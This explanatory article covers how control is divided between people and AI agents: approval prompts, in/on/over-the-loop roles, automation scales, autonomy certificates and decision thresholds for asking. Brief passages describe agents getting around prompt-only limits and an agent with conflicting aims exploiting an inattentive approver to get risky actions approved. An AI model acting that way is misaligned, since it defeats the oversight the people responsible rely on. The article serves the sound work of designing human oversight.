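# Human control and levels of automation in AI system design

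## What it means to divide control between a person and a machine

In system design, dividing control between a person and a machine means deciding which steps the machine takes alone, which it may take only with the person's consent, and which stay with the person. The basic decision, which engineers call function allocation, is which tasks the person does and which the machine does. Designers of cockpits and control rooms faced it long before chatbots existed, but it has become more pressing with AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot that only produces text leaves every action to its reader, but if the same model can use a company's payment system, someone has to decide when it may make payments.

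### One refund, four arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop runs an AI agent that can read the message, look up the order, compare the complaint with the returns policy and issue the refund.

The shop could let the agent only draft a reply. A support clerk then reads the draft, looks at the photograph of the kettle, makes any changes she wants and issues the payment herself. Or the agent could prepare the refund and wait for the clerk to answer an approval prompt, which is a request that a person permit one specific action before the system takes it. Here, the clerk would approve or reject paying $60 to this customer for this order. Under a looser arrangement, the agent pays immediately and adds a line to a report that the clerk reads in the afternoon. Under the loosest, the agent pays and nobody reviews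 the payment unless a complaint or an audit later draws attention to it.

When all goes well, the customer gets $60 under every arrangement. If the agent misreads the order and settles on $600 but can only draft the payment, the clerk would have to enter the wrong sum herself. With an approval prompt, she catches the mistake if she reads the number. With a report, she learns of it after the money has left. Without a prompt or a report, the shop may find out at the end of the quarter or never.

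Governments now describe similar options to businesses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, lists four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, only significant steps such as any payment, only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or no actions at all, perhaps auditing them afterwards. Researchers have turned similar lists into numbered scales.

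A company can allocate functions between people and a machine differently for each type of task. Dayos, a Singapore-based seller of office automation, did this for its own IT help desk, according to a case study that IMDA published. Before its AI agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three counts: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, by proposing a fix and adjusting it until the employee who raised the ticket is satisfied. A reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault and writes up a remedy, which an engineer has to sign off. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case study reports a saving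 of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos divided the work well.

### Capability, autonomy and control

The agent is equally capable in all four versions of the refund story, but its autonomy differs. Capability is what the system can do, while autonomy is how far the shop permits it to act without a person's involvement. Control is distinct from both and refers to what a person can effectively change.

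*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates autonomy from capability by treating autonomy as a decision that developers make and could make differently for the same agent. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a program that can call only a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point to the risk of giving a weak model broad credentials. They also criticize the use of "more agentic" for at least four different changes, none of which implies the others: a stronger model, richer software around the model, a longer-running task, or access to a setting where mistakes do more harm.

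Judging capability also takes care, because an agent that can do a task once may not do it every time. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and its errors are independent, its chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*. A refund agent that gets 95% of cases right would get twenty in a row right only about 36% of the time. They cite τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates retail and airline customer service, where consistency over repeated attempts fell well below the success rate on a single attempt.

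Capability and autonomy are easier to separate in a definition than in a measurement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes to test an agent with a person on standby. The agent first works alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the person helps a little, then more, until it passes, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. An agent that passes alone gets the highest level, but a shop could still require that same agent to ask before every payment. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle, which is useful to know but different from how much its owner has granted.

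A requirement to get permission can also be enforced more or less strongly. The shop can write "never pay without approval" into the agent's instructions, or it can set up the payment system to refuse any refund a clerk hasn't approved. The agent's stated autonomy is the same either way, but in the first case the clerk's control depends on the agent following its instructions. IMDA prefers the second kind of limit. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, it warns that limits placed only in the prompt can fail because an agent may get around them or lose track of them.

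Zhu and Cai say that effective control requires a person to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the system, withdraw its credentials and restore a safe state. If an agent consults someone only after doing something irreversible, they call this "notification rather than control". Whether the pay-and-report arrangement gives the clerk control over a refund therefore depends on whether she can still cancel it when she gets the report. She can if the shop holds each refund for an hour. Once the money is in the customer's bank, she can only ask for it back and tighten the rules for later refunds. IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data and sending messages.

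A clerk who can refuse each refund formally has full control, but the approval prompt may show only an order number, and she may have three hundred prompts to clear in a morning. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details, while a person who sees every step may miss the one that matters. IMDA suggests modest remedies: keeping the request short, stating the risk, letting the person edit a complex plan before it runs, and asking for a written reason with each decision on a high-risk action. In the kettle example, a usable prompt would show the $600 refund next to the $60 price.

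Human oversight, in its useful sense, means that a person monitors a system and can correct, stop or overrule it. Some definitions are looser. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe oversight as mechanisms through which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" what a system does. Because of the "or", this would include someone who only reads reports afterward and cannot act on them. But their argument supports the stricter sense, since they hold that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight and that current agents tend to wear down the attention and skill an overseer needs.

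### In, on and over the loop

Much of the writing on oversight describes a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person *in* the loop approves each action. A clerk who sends a refund herself is in the loop, and so is one who answers a prompt before the system sends it. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued in 2020, counts a person as in the loop when no decision takes effect without an affirmative act by a human.

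A person *on* the loop watches while the system acts and can step in. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, gives the example of a bank whose software blocks suspicious transactions while an analyst reviews and reverses some of them. The refund clerk is on the loop if she watches a live list of payments with a cancel button beside each.

A person *over* the loop sets the goals and limits but does not decide individual cases. The shop's manager might let the agent refund up to $100 on orders less than thirty days old, cap the daily total, and review the figures once a month. If the manager has done this work, a human is over the loop even when the agent pays refunds without anyone seeing them first. If nobody has, the system is outside human control, though a customer would see no difference.

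The terminology is not settled. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as one position, which it illustrates with a driver who changes the route while a navigation system runs. datos.gob.es calls the goal-setting position "human in command". Whatever the terms, watching payments and writing the rules for them are different jobs, done at different times and usually by different people. They also go wrong in different ways, since a watcher can miss a bad refund, while a manager can write a limit that lets a thousand of them through.

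Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "in the loop" to three fields that used it for different purposes. The human's role was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in debates over autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback that improves the system in machine learning. A clerk who clicks "approve" may be doing all three at once. She checks for mistakes and gives the shop's consent, and her click may become training data that marks the agent's proposal as good, which is a false signal if she clicked without reading.

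Higher volume makes it harder to keep people in the loop. One clerk can read twenty refunds a day but not twenty thousand, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Oversight also becomes harder to justify as the system improves, which the datos.gob.es article calls the central paradox of human oversight: if a model is right 99% of the time, why pay someone to watch it? At twenty thousand refunds a day, the remaining 1% is two hundred wrong payments. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much each one costs and whether anybody can reverse it. Shops can also combine positions, with a manager over the loop for all refunds, a supervisor on the loop for routine ones, and a clerk in the loop for any above $100.

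### Developer, deployer and user

So far "the shop" has stood for everyone on the human side, but in practice there are at least three parties: the developer who builds the system, the deployer who puts it into service, and the user who operates it. In the refund example, a software company might build the agent, the shop would deploy it, and the clerk would use it.

The developer, the shop and the clerk each control different things. The developer decides whether a cancel button exists and what an approval prompt shows. The shop sets the $100 limit, hires the clerks and decides how many prompts each must answer in an hour. The clerk decides about the refund in front of her, within the limits the other two set. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, who must pursue their own task while supervising the agent.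 They want developers to build interfaces that help people stay aware of what an agent is doing, and deployers to provide training, breaks and rotation between tasks.

One party may hold several roles. If the shop writes its own agent, it is both developer and deployer, and a sole trader who builds an agent and runs it from a laptop holds all three roles. There can also be more roles than these. IMDA separates the company that trains the underlying model from those that provide the platform, the tools and the finished application, and notes that a single organisation may hold more than one of these roles.

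The customer is hard to place in this scheme. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. By that definition, a customer who types a complaint into the shop's chat window is the user, although she has no say over the agent's permissions and may not know that it has any. Zhu and Cai put affected people in a separate category. These people feel the consequences without having delegated anything, so they need a way to learn of a decision, contest it and get a remedy. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses needs all three, and an approval prompt on the clerk's screen does not provide them.

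### Two questions, and what could answer them

If the clerk approved the $600 refund, she is the most obvious person to blame, but the shop gave her three hundred prompts that morning, and the developer designed a prompt that left out the price of the kettle. The clerk, the shop and the developer may each have had too little control or knowledge to be blamed fairly, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

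Dividing control raises two questions that recur throughout the subject. The first is which division leads the person and machine together to make fewer or less serious mistakes. The second is who is accountable when the division fails. A good answer to one can be a poor answer to the other. For example, a shop that adds a clerk so that every payment has a person's name on it makes it easier to say who is accountable, but may not prevent any bad refunds.

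The two questions need different kinds of evidence. We can use theory to define the terms and work out what follows from stated assumptions, such as when an interruption is worse than the mistake it would prevent. But we need experiments to find out whether real clerks read their prompts. For example, a researcher can show two groups the same wrong refund, give only one group a prompt that shows the price, and count who catches the mistake. The usual doubt about such experiments is whether people behave the same way during an hour in a laboratory as they do over a year at a help desk.

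Field data from deployed systems have a different weakness, since a log records that someone approved a payment but not whether she looked at it. Companies also publish much of this data about their own products, and Zhu and Cai warn that such records typically lack independent replication and a full count of the cases in which failures could have occurred.

Surveys can show how much control people say they want and whom they say they would blame, but people may act differently when a prompt appears. Accident reports reconstruct a failure step by step, often in detail that no experiment could ethically reproduce. They are a poor guide to how common the failure is, because investigators don't study the days when nothing goes wrong. Law bears most directly on who is responsible, since statutes assign duties to developers and deployers, and courts decide who pays. But a court rules on the case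 and the legal standard before it, so a shop can win a lawsuit even if its division of control still lets the wrong refunds through.

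## Scales of automation, from ten levels to five user roles

The four refund arrangements run roughly from least to most autonomy for the agent. Engineers started with a list, and since the 1970s they have tried to order such arrangements on scales, first for undersea robots and later for aircraft, cars and AI agents.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements comparing people with machines. They credited people with six advantages: noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They credited machines with five: reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and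 then erasing it, reasoning from a rule to a case (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts.

A designer who follows Fitts's list gives each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. Some of the entries are now out of date. An AI refund agent can recognise a crack in a photograph and recall every clause of the returns policy, jobs Fitts would have left to the clerk. It is also less dependable at repetition than the machines he had in mind, since it may handle the same complaint differently on two runs.

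Engineers still cite the list despite decades of criticism. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* attributes this to the list meeting six criteria for appraising scientific theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. But a theory can be plausible without helping anyone build a safer system. The list also assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine. For example, it would have either a clerk or the machine decide on a refund, which leaves no place for an approval prompt.

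### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described what lies between the two extremes. They were reviewing how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Deep water was dangerous for divers, the tasks varied too much for fixed automation, and nobody could yet build a robot to do them alone. The practical course was to leave planning to the operator and give the computer short stretches of work. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building an experimental arm that worked this way. An operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, run them by pressing a button, and regain control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

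Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The right-hand column shows each one applied to the cracked kettle.

| Level | Division of work | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The clerk decides on $60 and tells the system to send it |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The system lists a refund, a replacement and a voucher |
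| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | It lists all three and recommends the refund |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | It drafts a $60 refund for the clerk to enter or ignore |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | It pays when the clerk clicks "approve" |
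| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | It pays in an hour unless the clerk cancels |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | It pays and adds a line to the afternoon report |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | It pays, and the clerk can look up the payment |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether the person should know | It pays and alerts the clerk only to refunds it classes as unusual |
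| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | It decides which complaints to act on and whether anyone hears of them |

The steps differ in kind as well as in degree. Up to level 4, the computer gives increasing help with the choice, but the person still has to act. At level 5, the computer starts to act. The effect of doing nothing reverses between levels 5 and 6, so a distracted clerk blocks a refund at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. From level 7 upward, the computer acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. The numbers therefore rank the levels without measuring the gaps between them, and going from 5 to 6 could matter far more to the shop than going from 7 to 8.

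Later authors changed the wording of the levels, so two engineers who both refer to "level 3" may have different systems in mind. In a version from 2000 that engineers often reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1, narrows the options to a few at level 3, and gives the person a limited time to veto at level 6.

### A separate level for each stage

A single level is hard to assign if the machine does one part of the job alone and needs permission for another. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the job into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They described intermediate levels by who does each part. They aimed to keep operators involved enough to know what was going on and to take over when needed.

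*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents the version that most later work builds on. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposes that designers set the level of automation separately for each stage. The ten-level scale's wording fits the choosing stage best. For the other stages, the paper describes automation more loosely as running from low to high.

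Acquiring information, the first stage, is a good example of why the split matters. Suppose the customer sends a long complaint with five photographs. The refund agent could highlight the sentence about the crack and leave the rest visible, or pass on only a summary and one photograph. The clerk gives final approval in both cases, so both count as level 5 on the original scale. But in the second design, if the agent filters out the photograph that shows a different kettle, she has no way to notice. Under the four-stage model, this design has more automation at the first stage, where the error occurs.

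Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing levels. The designer decides which stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. She then works out what those levels would do to the people in the system. Four effects on people serve as the primary criteria:

- mental workload
- situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to follow
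- complacency, or failing to check a machine because it is usually right
- loss of skill

If the levels do badly on these, she changes them and checks again. Then she considers secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts fit together. These may lead her to revise the levels again.

For the refund agent, the shop might start with high automation at every stage, with payments at level 7. The clerk's workload falls because she no longer has three hundred prompts to clear. Her situation awareness may fall too, and she may not notice that cracked kettles have tripled this month. If the afternoon report is nearly always right, she'll probably stop reading it closely, and after a year she may have forgotten how to judge a disputed return. The shop could respond by lowering the choosing stage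 to level 5 for refunds above $100, while still letting the agent gather and analyse the information. It would then apply the secondary criteria, considering that the agent gets 95% of cases right, that a wrong $60 payment costs the shop little, and that nobody can reverse a payment once it reaches the customer's bank.

More reliable automation does better on the secondary criteria, but it also gives the clerk more reason to stop checking. The procedure has no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, so the designer has to judge how much lost skill an hour of saved work is worth. A design standard from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, is stricter. It permits designers to automate a function only if this improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or the person's performance of the task. Read literally, the condition on involvement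 would rule out most of the upper half of the ten-level scale, since each step there takes something away from the person.

### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its levels of driving automation in 2014. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within the area and conditions its maker has set, and a level 5 car wouldn't need one anywhere.

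Engineers dispute level 3 because of the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over from a machine after only watching it for a while. A level 3 driver may not even have been watching. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, and in that time the driver may have to put down a phone, look up, understand the traffic and decide what to do. Supporters answer that carmakers can restrict level 3 to easy conditions and have the car warn the driver early. This works for a motorway exit on the car's map but less well for a mattress on the road, when the system may detect that it needs the driver too late to give her much warning. Some critics want carmakers to go directly from level 2 to level 4, so that either the driver is watching or the car can stop safely without her.

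The driver's job therefore doesn't get steadily easier as the SAE level rises. Between levels 2 and 3, the driver has less to do, but taking over when needed becomes harder.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, defines five levels by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy is a matter of design, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the request the same at every level. Its imagined agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

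| Level and role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request while the user plans | Planning the work; calling on the agent, or approving its actions beforehand | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Taking over work or handing it back; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
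| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approving such actions; setting in advance which ones need approval | Devin, SWE-agent, Manus |
| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

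As an *operator*, the user decides to look for reports first and data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when she clicks a button, and offers to complete her code. She makes judgements such as which source to trust. The three researchers think this role suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to get better at a task.

A *collaborator* gets a draft plan from the agent and edits it directly. She might keep the data analysis for herself and have the agent read reports. If the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it tells her, and she decides whether the article is worth getting. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, she can take over and finish the work.

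A *consultant* has less direct control. She can comment on the agent's document, pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to edit the document or take over the task. If she wants the research questions settled before any data analysis, she tells the agent, which rewrites its plan. The agent also has to know when she has something useful to contribute, and may need to work with her for a while to learn this.

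An *approver* can also see the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for her feedback on it. Before the agent starts, she can specify which actions need her permission, such as anything that involves a login screen. Later it may ask her for a password, or for approval to write a report in casual bullet points. She can accept or reject that format, whereas a consultant would have discussed it with the agent. Feng and his co-authors recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that she may start to approve actions without thinking, and that an agent whose aims conflict with hers could exploit her inattention to get risky actions approved.

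An *observer* can read the activity log and shut the agent down but cannot correct it. The researchers concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions when the material is so complex that a person's intervention would introduce errors, or when the agent runs in a closed simulation where its mistakes can't affect anything outside.

The five roles show more clearly than the ten levels how a person can intervene. Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers consent and reporting, but it does not separate a user who can edit a plan from one who can only comment on it. However, a user in the five-role scheme may be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent could get all its approvals from software. A buyer who sees "approver" on a product would have to find out whether the approver is a person.

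### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation organisation METR, or a company.

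To get a certificate, the developer would give the body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. This is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. The body would run its own tests and either issue the certificate or request changes. A new tool or a different setting would invalidate the certificate, although a minor update might qualify for a quicker renewal.

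Examiners could use certificates to decide what to focus on. They would concentrate on long-term planning for a level 5 agent, and on how the agent decides when to consult the user for a level 3 agent. Certificates could also help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

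The proposed test for measuring autonomy finds the least help an agent needs to pass a benchmark, whereas a certificate has to guarantee that the agent never goes above its permitted level. Successful benchmark runs are weak evidence that it never will. An examiner would learn more by checking whether the software blocks a payment that nobody has approved.

The other difficulty comes from their own example. They imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so after a simple approval from the user, and note that the risks are similar. If so, a lower level on the certificate doesn't mean much unless the user takes her approvals seriously. Whether she does depends on the prompts and how many she gets, and this can change after the certificate is issued without any change to the agent.

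### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose a programmer tells her company's coding agent that the login page crashes for customers with an apostrophe in their name. The agent searches the company's code, finds a likely cause, chooses a fix, edits a separate copy of the code and runs the tests, all without asking her. It then shows her the changed lines and waits for her approval before adding them to the live product.

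| Scheme | Classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | 5 for the live product; 7 for edits to the copy | She must approve the release but sees the edits only afterwards |
| Four stages | High for acquiring and analysing; intermediate for choosing; high for acting, apart from the release | The agent finds and diagnoses the fault alone, and she can reject its chosen fix |
| Five roles | 4, approver | The agent needs her only for a consequential action |

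The same agent ranks in the middle of the ten-level scale but second from the top of the five roles. This is because level 5 of the older scale applies to one decision, whether to release the fix, while the approver role applies to the whole job, including the dozens of smaller choices the agent makes before the programmer sees anything.

The four-stage model is the most useful of the three when the agent misdiagnoses the bug. The crash might come from a shared file that the agent never opened, so its fix only hides the crash on the login page. The changed lines look sensible and the tests pass. The programmer can reject the fix, but nothing on her screen points to the unopened file. A designer who considered each stage separately would see that nobody checks the search or the diagnosis, and might have the agent list the files it read.

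If the company now makes the agent ask before every edit, each edit moves from 7 to 5 on the ten-level scale. The effect on the user's role is less clear. At the operator level, the user approves every action but also does the planning, whereas here the agent still plans the whole fix. In June 2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* placed the GitHub Copilot and Replit coding agents at level 3, and Devin and SWE-agent at level 4. These ratings describe each product as shown in public releases and demonstrations at the time, so the same product may be at a different level if a company changes its settings.

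### Objections to levels

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that moving a task from person to machine changes the rest of the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. When the shop brings in its agent, the clerk does fewer refunds, but she also has to learn what sort of mistakes the agent makes, keep track of limits somebody else has set, and judge a case from a screen when she used to read the customer's own words. None of these jobs existed before, so designers could not have allocated them from a list of existing tasks. Dekker and Woods want designers to start instead with the question of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

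This is a good argument against using Fitts's list mechanically. It is weaker against the four-stage model, because Parasuraman and colleagues themselves say that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and they put the effects on people first among their criteria. They later rejected Dekker and Woods's account of their model as a caricature. Still, their procedure has designers choose a level first and check its effects on people afterwards, so a designer in a hurry can skip the check.

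*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, criticizes a family of methods for getting people and robots to cooperate, from function allocation to adjustable autonomy, that use levels to assess the machine and divide tasks. The paper argues that a single number leaves out interdependence, the ways people and robots rely on each other during the work. For example, two refund systems can both be at level 5 when one prompts the clerk with an order number and the other shows her the photograph and the price. She has the same formal power in both, but only the second system gives her the information she needs to use it.

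Their alternative is *coactive design*. The designer breaks the job into small steps and works out what each step requires, who can do it alone, and who could help, even when that help isn't essential. In the refund example, the agent can read the photograph but sometimes mistakes a reflection for a crack. The clerk can tell the difference if she sees the picture. From this, the designer works out what the agent and the clerk must each be able to observe about the other, predict about the other, and direct the other to do. The agent should mark the area it took for a crack and say what it will do next, and the clerk should be able to approve, reject, or send the agent back for another photograph. The result is a list of requirements for the screen and the software, which a designer can build from more directly than from "level 5".

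The method takes more work, because somebody has to go through every step, and the result is harder to put in a rule or a contract than a single number. The five user roles partly address the objection, because they specify what passes between user and agent, which the older scale mostly leaves out. But a company that adopts them still gets one number for a whole job.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. Its task force reviewed studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded, found the studies of little help to designers, and advised the department to abandon levels. It recommended that designers specify which cognitive functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer, how the division varies over a mission and between ranks, and what they give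 up by choosing that division. A single level would poorly describe both phases of a mission in which a drone flies itself to an area while its pilot watches several others, then needs her full attention once it arrives.

In response to that report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* against the beliefs that autonomy lies along a single dimension and that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning new systems. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises a related objection, that a system can have a lot of both automation and human control.

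### The defenders' reply

Kaber, who had helped design the 1999 levels, reopened the argument in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he notes in his lead paper the criticisms that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", and that they address the wrong design question.

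The criticism about responsibility is hard to answer. If the clerk approves the $600 refund, "level 5" shows that she made the final decision, but not what the shop and the developer contributed to the mistake. Nobody designed the scale to assign responsibility, but companies and regulators may still read it that way.

Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, raise the practical problem of getting data on human performance. Fitts had called in 1951 for a research programme to supply the data his comparisons needed. Nearly 35 years later, the researcher Harold Price still found a "general weakness of applicability" in methods for allocating functions, because they presumed large amounts of such data, adjusted to the conditions of each new design. A shop that wants to know how many wrong refunds its clerks would catch at level 5 has the same problem today. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome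 Kaber's suggestion that models should cover teamwork and trust as well as information processing.

In the same exchange, Wickens (2017) defends the framework in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, using a coarser measure, the *degree* of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates a later stage or works at a higher level within a stage. The model predicts that as the degree rises, routine performance improves and the operator has less to do, but is less aware of what is happening and copes worse when the automation fails. Wickens argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

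This claim is more modest than the one the critics attack, and easier to defend. It needs only a rough ordering of designs, so it doesn't matter much whether the coding agent is at level 5 or 7, and experiments on operators can test the prediction. If the trade-off holds, the shop should find that replacing prompts with an afternoon report makes ordinary days easier and bad days worse. To decide whether the change is worthwhile, the shop would still need to know how often the bad days come and how much harm an interruption does compared with a wrong refund.

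## Calculating when a system should act, ask or wait

Designers can use decision theory to weigh an interruption against a mistake. They put a value on each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to software that offers help unprompted.

His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that added automatic scheduling to the Outlook mail program. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate how likely she was to want an appointment from it. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could then draft the appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

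### Two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. The system can act or wait, and the user either wants the action or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The table gives illustrative utilities for a case where a colleague writes to the user to suggest lunch on Thursday, and its third row covers asking.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
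|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Waiting when she wants an appointment still scores 0.4, because she can make one herself.

The expected utility of acting is 1.0 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. For waiting it is 0.4 × *p* + 1.0 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.6*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.625, so without the option to ask, the system should act when *p* is above 62.5% and otherwise wait. The general formula is:

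threshold = *h* / (*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the harm of acting when she doesn't want it (1.0 − 0) and *b* is the benefit of acting when she does (1.0 − 0.4). Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the situation. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window does more harm and the threshold rises. If she is in a hurry, a missed appointment does her more harm and the threshold falls.

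Asking has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.1*p*. This is higher than the expected utility of waiting once *p* is above about 29%, and higher than that of acting until *p* reaches about 89%. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the system should ask when *p* is between them. At *p* = 70%, for example, the expected utility is 0.58 for waiting, 0.70 for acting and 0.87 for asking.

The band of probabilities in which asking is the best option narrows as questions become more annoying. LookOut could, for example, ask its questions through a talking cartoon character. If that lowered the utilities of asking to 0.7 and 0.5, asking would at best tie with the other two options, at a probability of exactly 62.5%, so the system should never ask.

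LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly assuming some utilities. If the program cannot ask, a user who sets the threshold for acting at 95% is treating an unwanted appointment as 19 times as bad as a missed one.

### Which question, and at what point

Horvitz assigns a fixed value to asking, but an agent booking a flight could ask about the price, the airline or the number of stops, and some answers would help more than others. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate how much the answer to each possible question would improve its choice, on average. The agent asks the best question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

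Their tests show why a fixed confidence threshold isn't enough. A correct guess was worth 1 point in an animal guessing game and 10 points in a medical diagnosis task. Suppose an agent is 90% sure in both, and one more question would reveal the correct answer. Asking would add about 0.1 points to the expected score in the game and 1 point in the diagnosis task, so if each question deducts half a point, the agent should ask only in the diagnosis task. Across four tasks and several question penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the language model's own estimates of its confidence, so an overconfident model will ask too few questions.

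For a long task, designers must also decide when the user should check the agent's work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observe that Horvitz's model covers single decisions, whereas an early mistake by an agent can spoil every later step. They weigh the time a user spends on each check against the time she would need to find an error, correct it and have the agent redo the work. In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents with planted mistakes. Checks along the way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But their model counts only time, and assumes that a user who checks a wrong step will notice the error. It therefore suits work the agent can redo, such as filling a shopping basket, better than it suits making a payment.

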